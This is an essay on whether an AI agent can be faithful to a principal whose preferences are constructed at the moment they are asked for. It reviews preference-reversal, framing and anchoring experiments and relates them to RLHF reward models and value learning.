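# What fidelity to a principal means if preferences are constructed at elicitation

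## What a faithful agent is supposed to match

An agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The agent might be a lawyer representing a client, a man making decisions for his brother who is under anesthetic, or software booking a traveler's flights. On the usual view, an agent is faithful if it does what the principal prefers.

That answer supposes that the principal already has a preference before the agent asks. Psychologists have gathered evidence for some fifty years that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it, and that a different but equivalent question can produce the opposite answer. They call such a preference constructed, and any procedure that draws out a preference (a choice, a rating, a price, an interview) an elicitation. If many preferences are constructed at elicitation, a faithful agent may have nothing to match until somebody asks,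 and what it then has to match may depend on how they asked. Doctors, pollsters and financial advisers have long faced this difficulty. AI systems make it more pressing because they learn what people want from very many answers and increasingly act on what they have learned.

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics, where they describe employers and employees, shareholders and managers, citizens and their representatives. Economists usually worry that agents have interests of their own, or know things the principal cannot check. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies this framework to AI. A human agent arrives with desires, whereas an AI system, on LaCroix's account, has only the objective function its makers programmed, a mathematical statement of what the system is to maximize. Problems can arise when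 that function departs from the principal's "true objective", or when one side has information the other lacks. LaCroix focuses mostly on how designers, companies, users and bystanders may all have a claim to be the principal. But even with one principal, the definition requires a true objective for the function to depart from.

AI companies use similar language. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first. The company called this value the foundation of its approach and explained it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A new subsection explains how conversations, memories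 and other context should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. "What matters to them" is broader than a ranking of options, but using a remark from last March to work out what a user prefers today still treats the preference as something that existed before the model inferred it.

### The ordinary picture

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the ordinary view of fidelity, which it calls preference matching, in order to argue against it. On this view, to be aligned with one person, an AI system should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. The view assumes that the principal has an ordering, which is a ranking of the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. The agent learns this ordering from what the principal says and does, then takes the highest-ranked option it can get. Suppose a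 diner likes the fish best, then the lamb, then the pasta, and sends a friend to the counter. If the fish has run out, a faithful friend comes back with lamb. An unfaithful friend, who has either got the ranking wrong or ignored it, might come back with pasta.

Economists usually represent the ordering with a utility function, which gives each option a number so that A's number is higher than B's exactly when the person prefers A to B. When outcomes are uncertain, the quantity to maximize is expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that any ordering that obeys certain axioms can be represented this way. This matters for AI because a computer can fit a utility function to data.

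Value learning is the attempt to infer from human behavior or answers what an AI system should pursue. One form, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from a record of what a person did and searches for a reward function (again, numbers attached to outcomes) that would make those actions sensible. People make slips, so the models allow for noise. The most common assumption, which goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

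P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

When β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows, she picks the best option almost every time. The noise makes her answers vary around a fixed ordering of the options.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the same idea to language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In the common version the model writes two replies to the same prompt and a human annotator marks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score *r*. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula. It makes the probability that a person prefers reply *x* to reply *y* the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

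P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins about 88%. Only differences count, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to one. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, and developers then train the language model to write replies that score highly. *A-IPO* (2025), a paper on preference training, describes the score as latent, meaning that it underlies and explains the comparisons. A latent preference, in the same sense, exists before the question and causes the answer, perhaps with some error.

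*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) mentions that reward models are also used outside this training step, to rank, filter and automatically evaluate a model's outputs. Assumptions about what human comparisons mean can therefore affect those uses too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list these assumptions in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*: each annotator has a preference about the reply, the task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They think this is a reasonable approximation when one reply is clearly better than the other, but they doubt it for harder judgments, such as whether a reply on a contested political subject is neutral.

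A digital twin is a language model that imitates one person. It receives data about that person, such as survey answers or an interview transcript, and then answers new questions as he or she would. A company might ask the twin about a new product instead of asking the customer. Unlike a reward model, which reduces many people's comparisons to a score, a twin gives an answer that its makers can check against the person's own.

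### How common the picture is

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, audited 94 papers on value alignment to find out what the field takes human values to be. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite any of four highly cited papers, and kept those in which value alignment was a central concern. Two team members reviewed each paper using a questionnaire. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values. 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% start from principles, and 87% use some form of utility maximization, openly or implicitly. One exception is OpenAI's 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which states that its procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labelers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

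The sample is biased toward the result. All four starting papers belong to the line of work that built RLHF, so papers citing them were always likely to discuss preferences. The audit also stops in 2024. The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, and 86% of the time on whether it relies on preferences or principles. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so I put no weight on the finding that 53% treat them as fixed.

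### What the picture assumes

An agent can match an ordering only if the principal's preferences form one, which requires them to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent, so someone with job offers in Lisbon and Leeds can say which she would rather take, or that she does not mind. Transitivity means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice. A person whose preferences run in a circle can become what economists call a money pump, paying a little for each swap until she is back with the drink she started with.

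Two further conditions concern how the question is asked. The first is description invariance, which requires that equivalent descriptions of the options yield the same ordering. For example, a patient who prefers surgery to radiation therapy when told that 90 of 100 people survive the operation should still prefer it when told that 10 of 100 die. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) takes this example from a study of lung cancer treatments. A frame is a feature of the question that doesn't change what is at stake, such as whether it gives the number of survivors or the number of deaths. Tversky and Kahneman count descriptions as equivalent if the decision maker would, on reflection, recognize them as versions of the same problem.

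Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking about preferences yield the same ordering. Someone who picks a concert ticket over a theater ticket, for example, should also put the higher price on the concert ticket. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) compares this with weighing. We can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance or by reading each one's weight off a sliding scale. Both methods identify the same object as heavier, which is part of the reason we believe that weight is a property of the object.

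Of these conditions, invariance is the hardest to give up. Tversky and Kahneman note that some theorists have abandoned transitivity, but that theories of choice tend to assume invariance without listing it as an axiom because it is so basic. Slovic concludes that without stability across equivalent descriptions and procedures, no utility function can represent a person's preferences.

A small piece of notation keeps the issue in view. Write an answer *a* as

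a = f(person, options, procedure)

where the procedure includes the wording, the order of the questions and the form of the reply. The ordinary picture holds only if the procedure drops out, so that every equivalent way of asking this person about these options gives the same ordering. Random slips do not threaten it, because they tend to cancel over many askings. A procedure that regularly pushes answers in one direction does, and experiments have found many that do. The Bradley-Terry formula has no place to record such a push: the score depends on the prompt and the reply, and the way in which the annotator met the comparison appears nowhere. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, find the same assumption throughout much of AI research, where preferences exist before action, stay largely the same across contexts, and await the right measurement.

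### Three umpires

Slovic opens with a baseball story that Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used in 1990 to distinguish three views of what a preference is. In the story, three umpires explain how they call pitches.

On one view, a value is like body temperature. It exists whether or not anyone measures it, and people report it as best they can, possibly with bias. Any effect the elicitation procedure has on the answer is a distortion, so a faithful agent should look for a better procedure or correct the answer.

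Another umpire says, "I call them as they are." On this view, people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. The preferences the agent should match don't depend on the elicitation procedure, so the agent can ask in whatever way is convenient.

The last umpire says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On this view, people commonly construct their values during elicitation, and the procedure helps shape those values. The answer still isn't arbitrary. Just as a pitch crosses the plate somewhere before the umpire rules on it, a person asked about two jobs has real considerations to draw on, such as the pay and the commute. But she may not have a finished ranking to report. Tversky and Thaler thought this view best fitted the evidence on preference reversals. Slovic applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as homes, careers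 and surgical treatments.

### A choice of health plan

Health insurance has all three of those features. Suppose Ruth's employer will pay for either of two plans, or give her a monthly cash payment if she wants neither. Plan A lets her keep her doctor and covers most routine visits. Plan B has a narrower list of doctors but puts a large sum each year into an account for medical bills. Ruth has told her AI assistant to enroll her before the deadline, and the assistant has two of her answers on file. When she saw the plans side by side, she chose A. On a separate form, she wrote the smallest monthly payment she would accept in place of each plan, which was $400 for A and $450 for B. She understood both questions, and neither her health nor her finances changed in between.

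If procedure invariance holds, her prices mean that she is indifferent between plan A and $400, and between plan B and $450. She prefers $450 to $400, so by transitivity she prefers B to A. Yet she chose A. This is a preference reversal, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite rankings. Slovic gives the same derivation for pairs of gambles, and concludes that a reversal implies that transitivity, procedure invariance, or both fail.

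More accurate prediction would not help the assistant much. A perfect digital twin of Ruth would also choose A and price B higher. If she has a latent ranking, at least one of her answers does not match it, but the answers do not show which. Researchers often describe reversals like hers as "overpricing" of the option with the larger sum of money. As Slovic points out, that label means only that price and choice disagree, not that the choice is her true preference. If she had no ranking until she answered, she has now produced two, and the assistant can enroll her in only one plan.

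## How the question changes the answer

Ruth's two answers follow a pattern that psychologists first produced deliberately. In the 1960s, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, at the Oregon Research Institute, noticed that people's choices between gambles depended mostly on the probabilities of winning and losing, while the prices they put on gambles depended mostly on the sums of money. They reasoned that they should therefore be able to design two gambles such that a person would choose one but put a higher price on the other.

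*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments in which college students chose between two bets and also priced each one. Each pair contained a "P bet", with a high probability of winning a modest amount, and a "$ bet", with a lower probability of winning a large one. In the largest experiment, with 173 students and imaginary money, 127 students later asked a higher price for the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. Students averaged about 3 on a four-point scale of how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, whether or not they reversed in this way, so they were not choosing idly between options they found equal.

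### Two bets in Las Vegas

Students playing for imaginary money may not try very hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic moved the experiment to a casino. For ten weeks a professional dealer ran their game on the balcony of the Four Queens in downtown Las Vegas, with a computer screen and a roulette wheel. Players bought 250 chips at a value they picked themselves, in practice 5, 10 or 25 cents each. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, analyzed 53 completed games by 44 people, who included seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. One of the pairs was this:

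| | Chance of winning | Amount won | Chance of losing | Amount lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P bet | 11/12 | 12 chips | 1/12 | 24 chips |
| $ bet | 2/12 | 79 chips | 10/12 | 5 chips |

The two bets are worth the same on average:

P bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips

$ bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = (158 − 50)/12 = 9 chips

Players first went through the pairs, choosing a bet from each and playing it. Then they received the bets again, one at a time, as their own, and had to name the smallest number of chips for which they would sell each one. The dealer used the roulette wheel to generate a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the player's price, she sold the bet and received the counteroffer. If it was lower, she played the bet. Because her price determined whether she sold but not how much she received, she could gain nothing by exaggerating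 it. Asking more than the bet was worth to her could only make her turn down an offer she would rather have taken.

For the pair in the table, Slovic reports that players chose the two bets about equally often but priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time. Of the players who chose the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher. Results for the other favorable pairs were similar. Players chose the P bet 229 times in all, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the $ bet higher. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher, happened in only 25 of 255 cases. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought random mistakes could not explain this difference.

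The casino game also included unfavorable bets, made by swapping the wins and losses of the favorable ones. These help test whether gamblers ask high prices for favorable bets because they like to bargain or would rather play than sell. Players paid the dealer to take an unfavorable bet away, so a taste for playing or for high prices should have worked against the effect. In 85 of the 112 cases in which players chose the unfavorable $ bet over the P bet, they then offered to pay more to get rid of the $ bet than to get rid of the P bet. This evidence is less clean because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to drop 182 of 530 pairs of answers, mostly because the player had priced one bet as attractive and the other as unattractive. The stakes were also modest, with an average loss of $2.36 a game, but players gambled their own money for one to four hours in a place where many of them had experience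 of gambling.

### How to drain someone of money

A person who keeps to this pattern can lose money without placing a bet. Suppose a player prefers the P bet to the $ bet, but says the P bet is worth 10 chips to her and the $ bet 15. The experimenter starts with both bets and makes three offers.

1. He sells her the $ bet for 15 chips, which is what she said it was worth.
2. He offers to swap it for the P bet. She prefers the P bet, so she agrees.
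3. He buys the P bet back for 10 chips, her own price.

The experimenter has both bets again, the player is 5 chips poorer, and he can repeat the offers. If she began with 250 chips, she would have 10 left after 48 rounds, too few to buy the $ bet again, and nobody would have spun the wheel. An AI assistant that treated each of her answers as a standing instruction would accept all three trades on her behalf.

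The sale of the $ bet is the weakest step, because it uses a selling price as a buying price. People usually ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students for the most they would pay to play each bet, reversals became less common but did not disappear. The pump works only on someone who, at her stated price, does not care whether she has the bet or the chips, which is how the casino instructions defined the price.

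Lichtenstein and Slovic also described the money pump to some of the people it would have worked on. In their last student experiment, 14 men played for real money after long individual instruction, and saw every bet three times before giving a final answer. Eleven of them reversed and were interviewed afterward. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only after they heard about the money pump. The other two refused and insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. Most of these students therefore regarded the inconsistency as something to fix. This gives some support to an agent that points it out, but the interviewer was pressing the students to change and grew more directive when they resisted. One student said that he used "two different models" to evaluate a bet and to pick one, and saw no reason to change either.

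Lichtenstein and Slovic did not insist that the behavior was irrational. Pricing a gamble is hard, and a rough method may work well enough when nobody has designed the situation to exploit it.

### The economists try to get rid of it

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Slovic recounts that they listed thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts that would make reversals irrelevant to economic theory. For example, people might not care enough about the outcome, their attitude to risk might change as they grew richer during the session, or they might be bargaining. They might also be indifferent with no way to say so, or behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott raised the incentives, controlled for income and for the order of the tasks, let people express indifference,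 tested for bargaining, and had economists run the sessions.

The reversals remained. Grether and Plott concluded that the problem went deeper than a lack of transitivity, and might mean that people were not optimizing anything even in very simple choices. Other economists tried harder to eliminate the reversals. Werner Pommerehne and colleagues raised the face value of the payoffs, and Robert Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each participant. Reilly observed somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott, but still many. Joyce Berg and colleagues ran a money pump on inconsistent participants and still observed reversals. According to Slovic, the reversals disappeared only in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties, although Collins and James (2015) describe one of the results he relies on as a reduction.

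### Which assumption fails

A reversal like Ruth's means that transitivity, procedure invariance or both have failed, but not which. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman took up this question in 1990. Call the high-probability bet H and the long shot L, and write C(H) and C(L) for the prices a person puts on them. The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to" and ~ means "is as good as". If procedure invariance holds, a reversal gives this chain:

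C(H) ~ H ≻ L ~ C(L) ≻ C(H)

The chain begins and ends with the same sum of money, which would have to be better than itself.

To tell the two failures apart, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a cash amount between the two prices and asked people to choose between the cash and each bet. For example, a player who prefers the P bet but prices it at 10 chips and the $ bet at 15 might be offered 12 chips. She can respond in four ways.

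| 12 chips or the $ bet? | 12 chips or the P bet? | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $ bet | 12 chips | Her choices run in a circle |
| 12 chips | 12 chips | She overpriced the $ bet |
| $ bet | P bet | She underpriced the P bet |
| 12 chips | P bet | She did both |

For example, a player who takes the 12 chips over either bet has a consistent ranking: chips, then P bet, then $ bet. Her price of 15 for the $ bet conflicts with this ranking, because she would rather have 12 chips than the bet.

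Between 40% and 50% of the responses in this experiment were reversals, the usual rate. About 10% of the reversals involved circular choices, and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two thirds of all the reversals. Richard Herrnstein and two colleagues reached similar conclusions with a somewhat different method.

Most of these people made choices that formed a consistent ordering, at least over the three options in the test. A faithful agent that asked only for choices would usually have seen nothing wrong, and could have fitted a utility function to them. It would have discovered the conflict only by asking for prices too, and even then it would not have known whether the choices or the prices were the better guide.

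### Why prices and choices come apart

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the high prices to anchoring and adjustment. A person who has to price an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win, because that is already a sum of money. She then lowers it to allow for the chance of losing, but usually by too little. Some students subtracted a constant, while others multiplied the prize by the probability of winning and ignored what they could lose. For a P bet the starting point is close to a sensible price, but for a $ bet it is far too high. In the experiment with 173 students, selling prices averaged 7 cents below expected value for the P bets and $3.56 above it for the $ bets.

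A choice offers no such starting point, and the students used different facts about the same bets when choosing than when pricing. Across 49 pairs in another of the experiments, the number of students who chose the P bet correlated 0.82 with how much more the $ bet could lose, but this difference had no effect on their prices. The ratio between the two prizes correlated 0.55 with the number who priced the $ bet higher, and not at all with the number who chose the P bet.

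Scale compatibility is a more general version of this idea. A feature of an option counts for more when it comes in the same units as the answer, so sums of money weigh more heavily when the answer is a sum of money. If this is right, prizes that are not money should produce fewer reversals. Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky tried bets on such prizes as a week's pass to the movie theaters in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The idea also predicts reversals where there is no gamble. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Most (74%) chose the earlier payment, but 75% of the time people put a higher cash value on the later one. In a study that recorded what people looked at on a computer screen, those who reversed spent more of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when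 choosing, which also fits the idea.

But a rate of 24% is still high, so compatibility can't be the full explanation. People also give the most important feature more weight when they choose than when they match, which means filling in a missing number to make two options equally good. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic named this the prominence effect. They asked people about two highway safety programs. Program X saved more lives than program Y but cost $55 million, which was more per life saved. When people saw all the figures, 67% chose X. Other groups filled in one missing figure. If someone answered that X would be as good as Y at a cost of $40 million, for example, that implied she would choose Y when X cost $55 million. Judged by these answers, only 4% favored X.

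Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggested that people who are asked to choose tend to follow a simple rule and take the option that is best on whatever matters most. This is easier than working out a trade-off and easier to defend, since "it saves more lives" is a good reason to give. In matching, people have to say how many dollars a life is worth. Pricing is a kind of matching too, because the price is the amount of money that would be as good as the option.

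Both effects could be influencing Ruth's answers. When she chooses between the plans, keeping her doctor is a good reason to pick plan A. When she has to write down a monthly payment, the money in plan B's account may count for more because it is already in dollars. She cares about both things, and either effect could occur even if she understands the plans. The form of the question gives one concern more weight than the other, and the assistant would need some further reason to say which weighting is hers.

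### Options seen together and alone

Pricing the bets in the casino game differed from choosing between them in two ways. Players gave a different kind of answer, and they saw the bets one at a time instead of side by side. One of the earlier students attributed his reversal to seeing the bets separately, saying the value of the $ bet changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews experiments that hold the kind of answer fixed and change only whether people see one option or two.

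In one study, students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Every student answered the same question, which was how much salary they would pay.

| | 70 programs, average 3.0 | 10 programs, average 4.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
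| Students who saw only one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee and colleagues attribute this to how easily people can evaluate a feature on its own. The students knew what a good grade average was, but they had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw a candidate with 10. People therefore give more weight to features that are hard to judge alone when they see the options together.

A further experiment tested the explanation by trying to remove the reversal. Students said what they would pay for two CD players. One held only 5 discs but had very low sound distortion (0.003%), and the other held 20 discs with higher distortion (0.01%). Students who saw both offered more for the player with better sound, $228 against $204. Students who saw only one offered $212 for the player with better sound and $256 for the one with larger capacity. Another group also learned that distortion in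 such machines ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%, which made the distortion figures easy to judge. In that group, the player with better sound drew higher offers whether students saw both players or only one.

In some of these cases we can say which answer is mistaken. Students who saw only one set of dishes offered more for a set of 24 intact pieces than for a set of 40 that contained the same 24, seven more intact pieces, and nine broken ones. People who saw both sets offered more for the larger one. The first answer is mistaken, because extra intact pieces are no reason to pay less. It is harder to say which answer is mistaken in the case of the programmers. Seeing two options side by side helps people judge what counts as a lot, but it can also draw their attention to a difference that would never matter once they had only one of the options. The people who train reward models usually compare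 two replies, but users of the finished system usually see only one.

### The same outcome in other words

The examples so far changed the form of the answer or the options shown. Changing only the wording can also change what people choose, which violates description invariance. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose A, the certain option.

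Another group read the same story with different descriptions. With program C, 400 people would die. With program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. C is the same as A, and D is the same as B, but only 22% chose C. Tversky and Kahneman argue that the words set a reference point. "Saved" makes the outcomes look like gains, and people prefer a sure gain to a gamble. "Die" makes them look like losses, and people will gamble to avoid a sure loss.

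Each student saw only one version, so no individual contradicted herself. But if the two groups were alike, a gap of 50 percentage points means that at least half of these students would have answered differently had they seen the other version. In the Many Labs project, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a clear framing effect, about half as strong as the original. That still implies that a sizable minority would answer differently depending on the wording.

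One objection is that the two wordings may not be fully equivalent. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, mention work by Craig McKenzie and colleagues suggesting that people learn something from a speaker's choice of words. Somebody who calls a glass half empty hints that it used to be full. A patient whose surgeon talks about survivors may likewise hear an implicit recommendation. She would then be responding sensibly to advice, and her two answers would not conflict, because she had different evidence each time. But an agent that wants to know what she thinks of the operation still has a problem, because her answer partly reflects what she takes the surgeon to recommend.

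### The order of thoughts

Query theory, developed by Eric Johnson, Elke Weber and their colleagues, tries to explain how a question can produce its answer. It holds that a person judges an option by putting a series of questions to her own memory, usually without noticing, rather than by looking up a stored value. She might ask about the option's good points first and turn to the bad points only when she runs out of good ones. The order depends on the task. Somebody who has to pick one of three CDs starts with what she likes about them, while somebody who has to reject one starts with what she dislikes. A homeowner naming a price thinks first of the house's attractions, while a buyer may start with its defects.

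The order matters because recalling some items makes related ones harder to recall for a while. This effect, called interference, is one of the oldest findings in research on memory. Weber and Johnson give the example of someone who has just moved and is trying to remember her new phone number. If the person on the line reads out the old number, she can't recall the new one. In the same way, thinking of good points first makes the bad points harder to recall, so a person finds more and better answers to whichever question she asks herself first.

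In the 1980s, Stephen Hoch asked people to list reasons why they would buy a product and reasons why they would not, and varied the order. Whichever list came first was longer, and people who began with reasons to buy were more likely to predict that they would buy, even though everyone had made both lists. Interference from the first list fades quickly, so the effect should disappear if people wait before making the prediction. When Hoch added a delay, the effect did disappear, and the list people had made last carried more weight.

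Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan used the theory in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007) to study why people put a higher price on things they own. People who have just received a coffee mug typically want about twice as much to give it up as people choosing between a mug and cash think it is worth. The usual explanation is that giving up the mug feels like a loss. Johnson and colleagues had participants report their thoughts as they decided, and found that owners and choosers thought of different things in a different order. Changing the order was enough to eliminate the gap, and could also create a similar gap between people who did not own a mug.

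These experiments support the theory better than some of the other evidence in Weber and Johnson's chapter, which relies partly on studies of priming, where a passing cue is supposed to change behavior. In one of these studies, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, but other researchers later failed to reproduce the result. Weber and Johnson see their account as describing the mental steps underlying most of the explanations above, rather than as a rival to them.

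Query theory changes what an agent might look for. Weber and Johnson hold that people build their preferences each time from a lasting store of memories and associations, and that a question draws on only part of it. If Ruth's assistant asks which plan she wants, she may think first of her doctor and the routine visits. If it asks which plan she could do without, she may think first of the bills plan A would leave her to pay. Everything she recalls can be true and important to her in both conversations, even if she chooses a different plan in each.

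## How much of a preference exists before it is asked for

The experiments on reversals and wording don't settle what people have, apart from memories, before they are asked a question. Ruth might already have a complete ranking of the two health plans but report it inaccurately. She might have only her attachment to her doctor and her worry about bills, or she might have nothing that bears on the choice. These hypotheses lead to different predictions.

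| Hypothesis | What exists before the question | If someone repeats the question | If someone asks in an equivalent way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy report | A fixed ordering | Answers scatter around the ordering | The same ordering, after averaging enough answers |
| Distorted report | A fixed ordering | Roughly the same skewed answer | A different answer, until someone corrects for the skew |
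| Raw materials | Tastes, values and memories, but no ordering | Steady answers where these agree, unsteady ones where they conflict | A different answer if different considerations come to mind |
| Nothing at all | Nothing relevant to the options | An arbitrary first answer, which later ones may follow | Even liking or disliking can depend on the question |

Only if Ruth's answers are noisy reports can her assistant find her ranking just by repeating the same question.

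### Averaging out the noise

The usual argument against noise is that reversals mostly go in one direction, while random mistakes should go in both. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, show that this argument is too quick. Suppose a woman likes a P bet and a $ bet equally and values both, on average, at the same sum of money, but her opinion of the $ bet varies more from day to day. An experimenter offers her a somewhat larger sum. She might still take the $ bet over the money 27% of the time, but the P bet only 7% of the time. Two circular patterns of choice are then possible:

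$ bet over money, money over P bet, P bet over $ bet: 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 ≈ 0.126

P bet over money, money over $ bet, $ bet over P bet: 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026

Among 100 people like her, 12 or 13 would show the classic reversal pattern and only two or three the opposite one, even though they all have consistent preferences apart from the noise.

Loomes and Pogrebna therefore asked the same people the same questions many times. In their first experiment, 101 people chose eight times between a 30% chance of £40 and a 70% chance of £15. They also chose four times between each bet and each of nine sums of money, from £4 to £12. How often someone took a bet over the money gives an estimate of its value to her. If she took it in 16 of the 36 choices, for example, the estimate is £7.50. By this measure, only ten people usually chose the bet they valued less. Nine of them reversed in the classic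 direction, choosing the 70% bet but valuing the 30% bet more, and the largest gap between their two values was £1.50.

The second experiment, with 184 people, added direct valuation. The bets were now a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. On four occasions, participants moved a slider to show what each bet was worth to them. To make this feel like choosing, Loomes and Pogrebna avoided any talk of buying or selling and mixed the valuations in with the choices.

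| | Values inferred from repeated choices | Values stated directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average value of the $ bet | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average value of the P bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| People with the classic reversal | 12 | 117 |
| People with the opposite reversal | 1 | 1 |

Eighty-five people, nearly half the sample, typically valued the $ bet at more than £12 but chose the P bet all eight times, even though it could never pay more than £12.

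Noise can't account for this, because the direct values in the comparison are each person's median over four attempts, which should have removed most of the random error. The distorted-report hypothesis does better, since the choices mostly fit together, but it has trouble explaining the stated values. If these were a skewed version of the values implied by the choices, the people whose choices placed the highest value on the $ bet should also have stated the highest values for it, and they barely did (the rank correlation was 0.17). Their stated values for two different $ bets, by contrast, correlated at 0.92. The participants seem to have had one orderly method for choosing and another, largely unrelated, for valuing. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which of the two reveals the true preference.

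### Do markets reveal preferences or train them?

Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to eliminate preference reversals, proposed in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but must discover them. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, quote his description of the reversals as "a product of inexperience and lack of motivation". If Plott is right, people discover their real preferences through practice, feedback and incentives, so an agent should give more weight to their later answers than to their earlier ones.

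The market experiments in which reversals faded seem to support him. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that the classic pattern could disappear when people made the same decisions repeatedly and saw the results. In a 1990 experiment, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran a money pump on people who reversed, and most soon stopped reversing.

But a person can stop reversing without discovering anything about her preferences. She can end her losses to a money pump by lowering her price for the $ bet or by choosing the $ bet, and these changes imply opposite preferences. In work by Jacinto Braga and colleagues (2009), which Kim and Hoffman summarize, feedback removed the classic reversal in the first few rounds, but in later rounds people began to reverse in the opposite direction. If they had been discovering a fixed preference, they should have stopped changing their answers when they reached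 it.

Kim and Hoffman had students watch each bet played ten times before making any decisions. The P bet offered a 35/36 chance of winning $4, and the $ bet an 11/36 chance of winning $16. Students who chose the P bet after watching asked an average of $5.42 for it and $4.04 for the $ bet, so their average prices agreed with their choices. Kim and Hoffman conclude that watching virtually removes the reversal, yet 15 of these 37 students still put a higher price on the $ bet. The average price for the P bet also exceeded the $4 it could pay, so although these students' prices matched their choices better, they had hardly learned what the bet was worth. Collins and James point out that fewer reversals require only a closer match between prices and choices, and they find that people who make more errors on other checks can reverse less.

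### A price from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tried to influence people's first answers with an unrelated number. They showed 55 business students six items, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down whether she would buy each item for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then the most she would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

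One explanation is that people often have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single one. An arbitrary number, or anchor, can determine where in that range their first answer falls, and they then keep later answers consistent with it.

In one experiment, researchers used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which people could hear before valuing it. They asked some of the 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times each. Those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, but their prices did not converge over the nine rounds.

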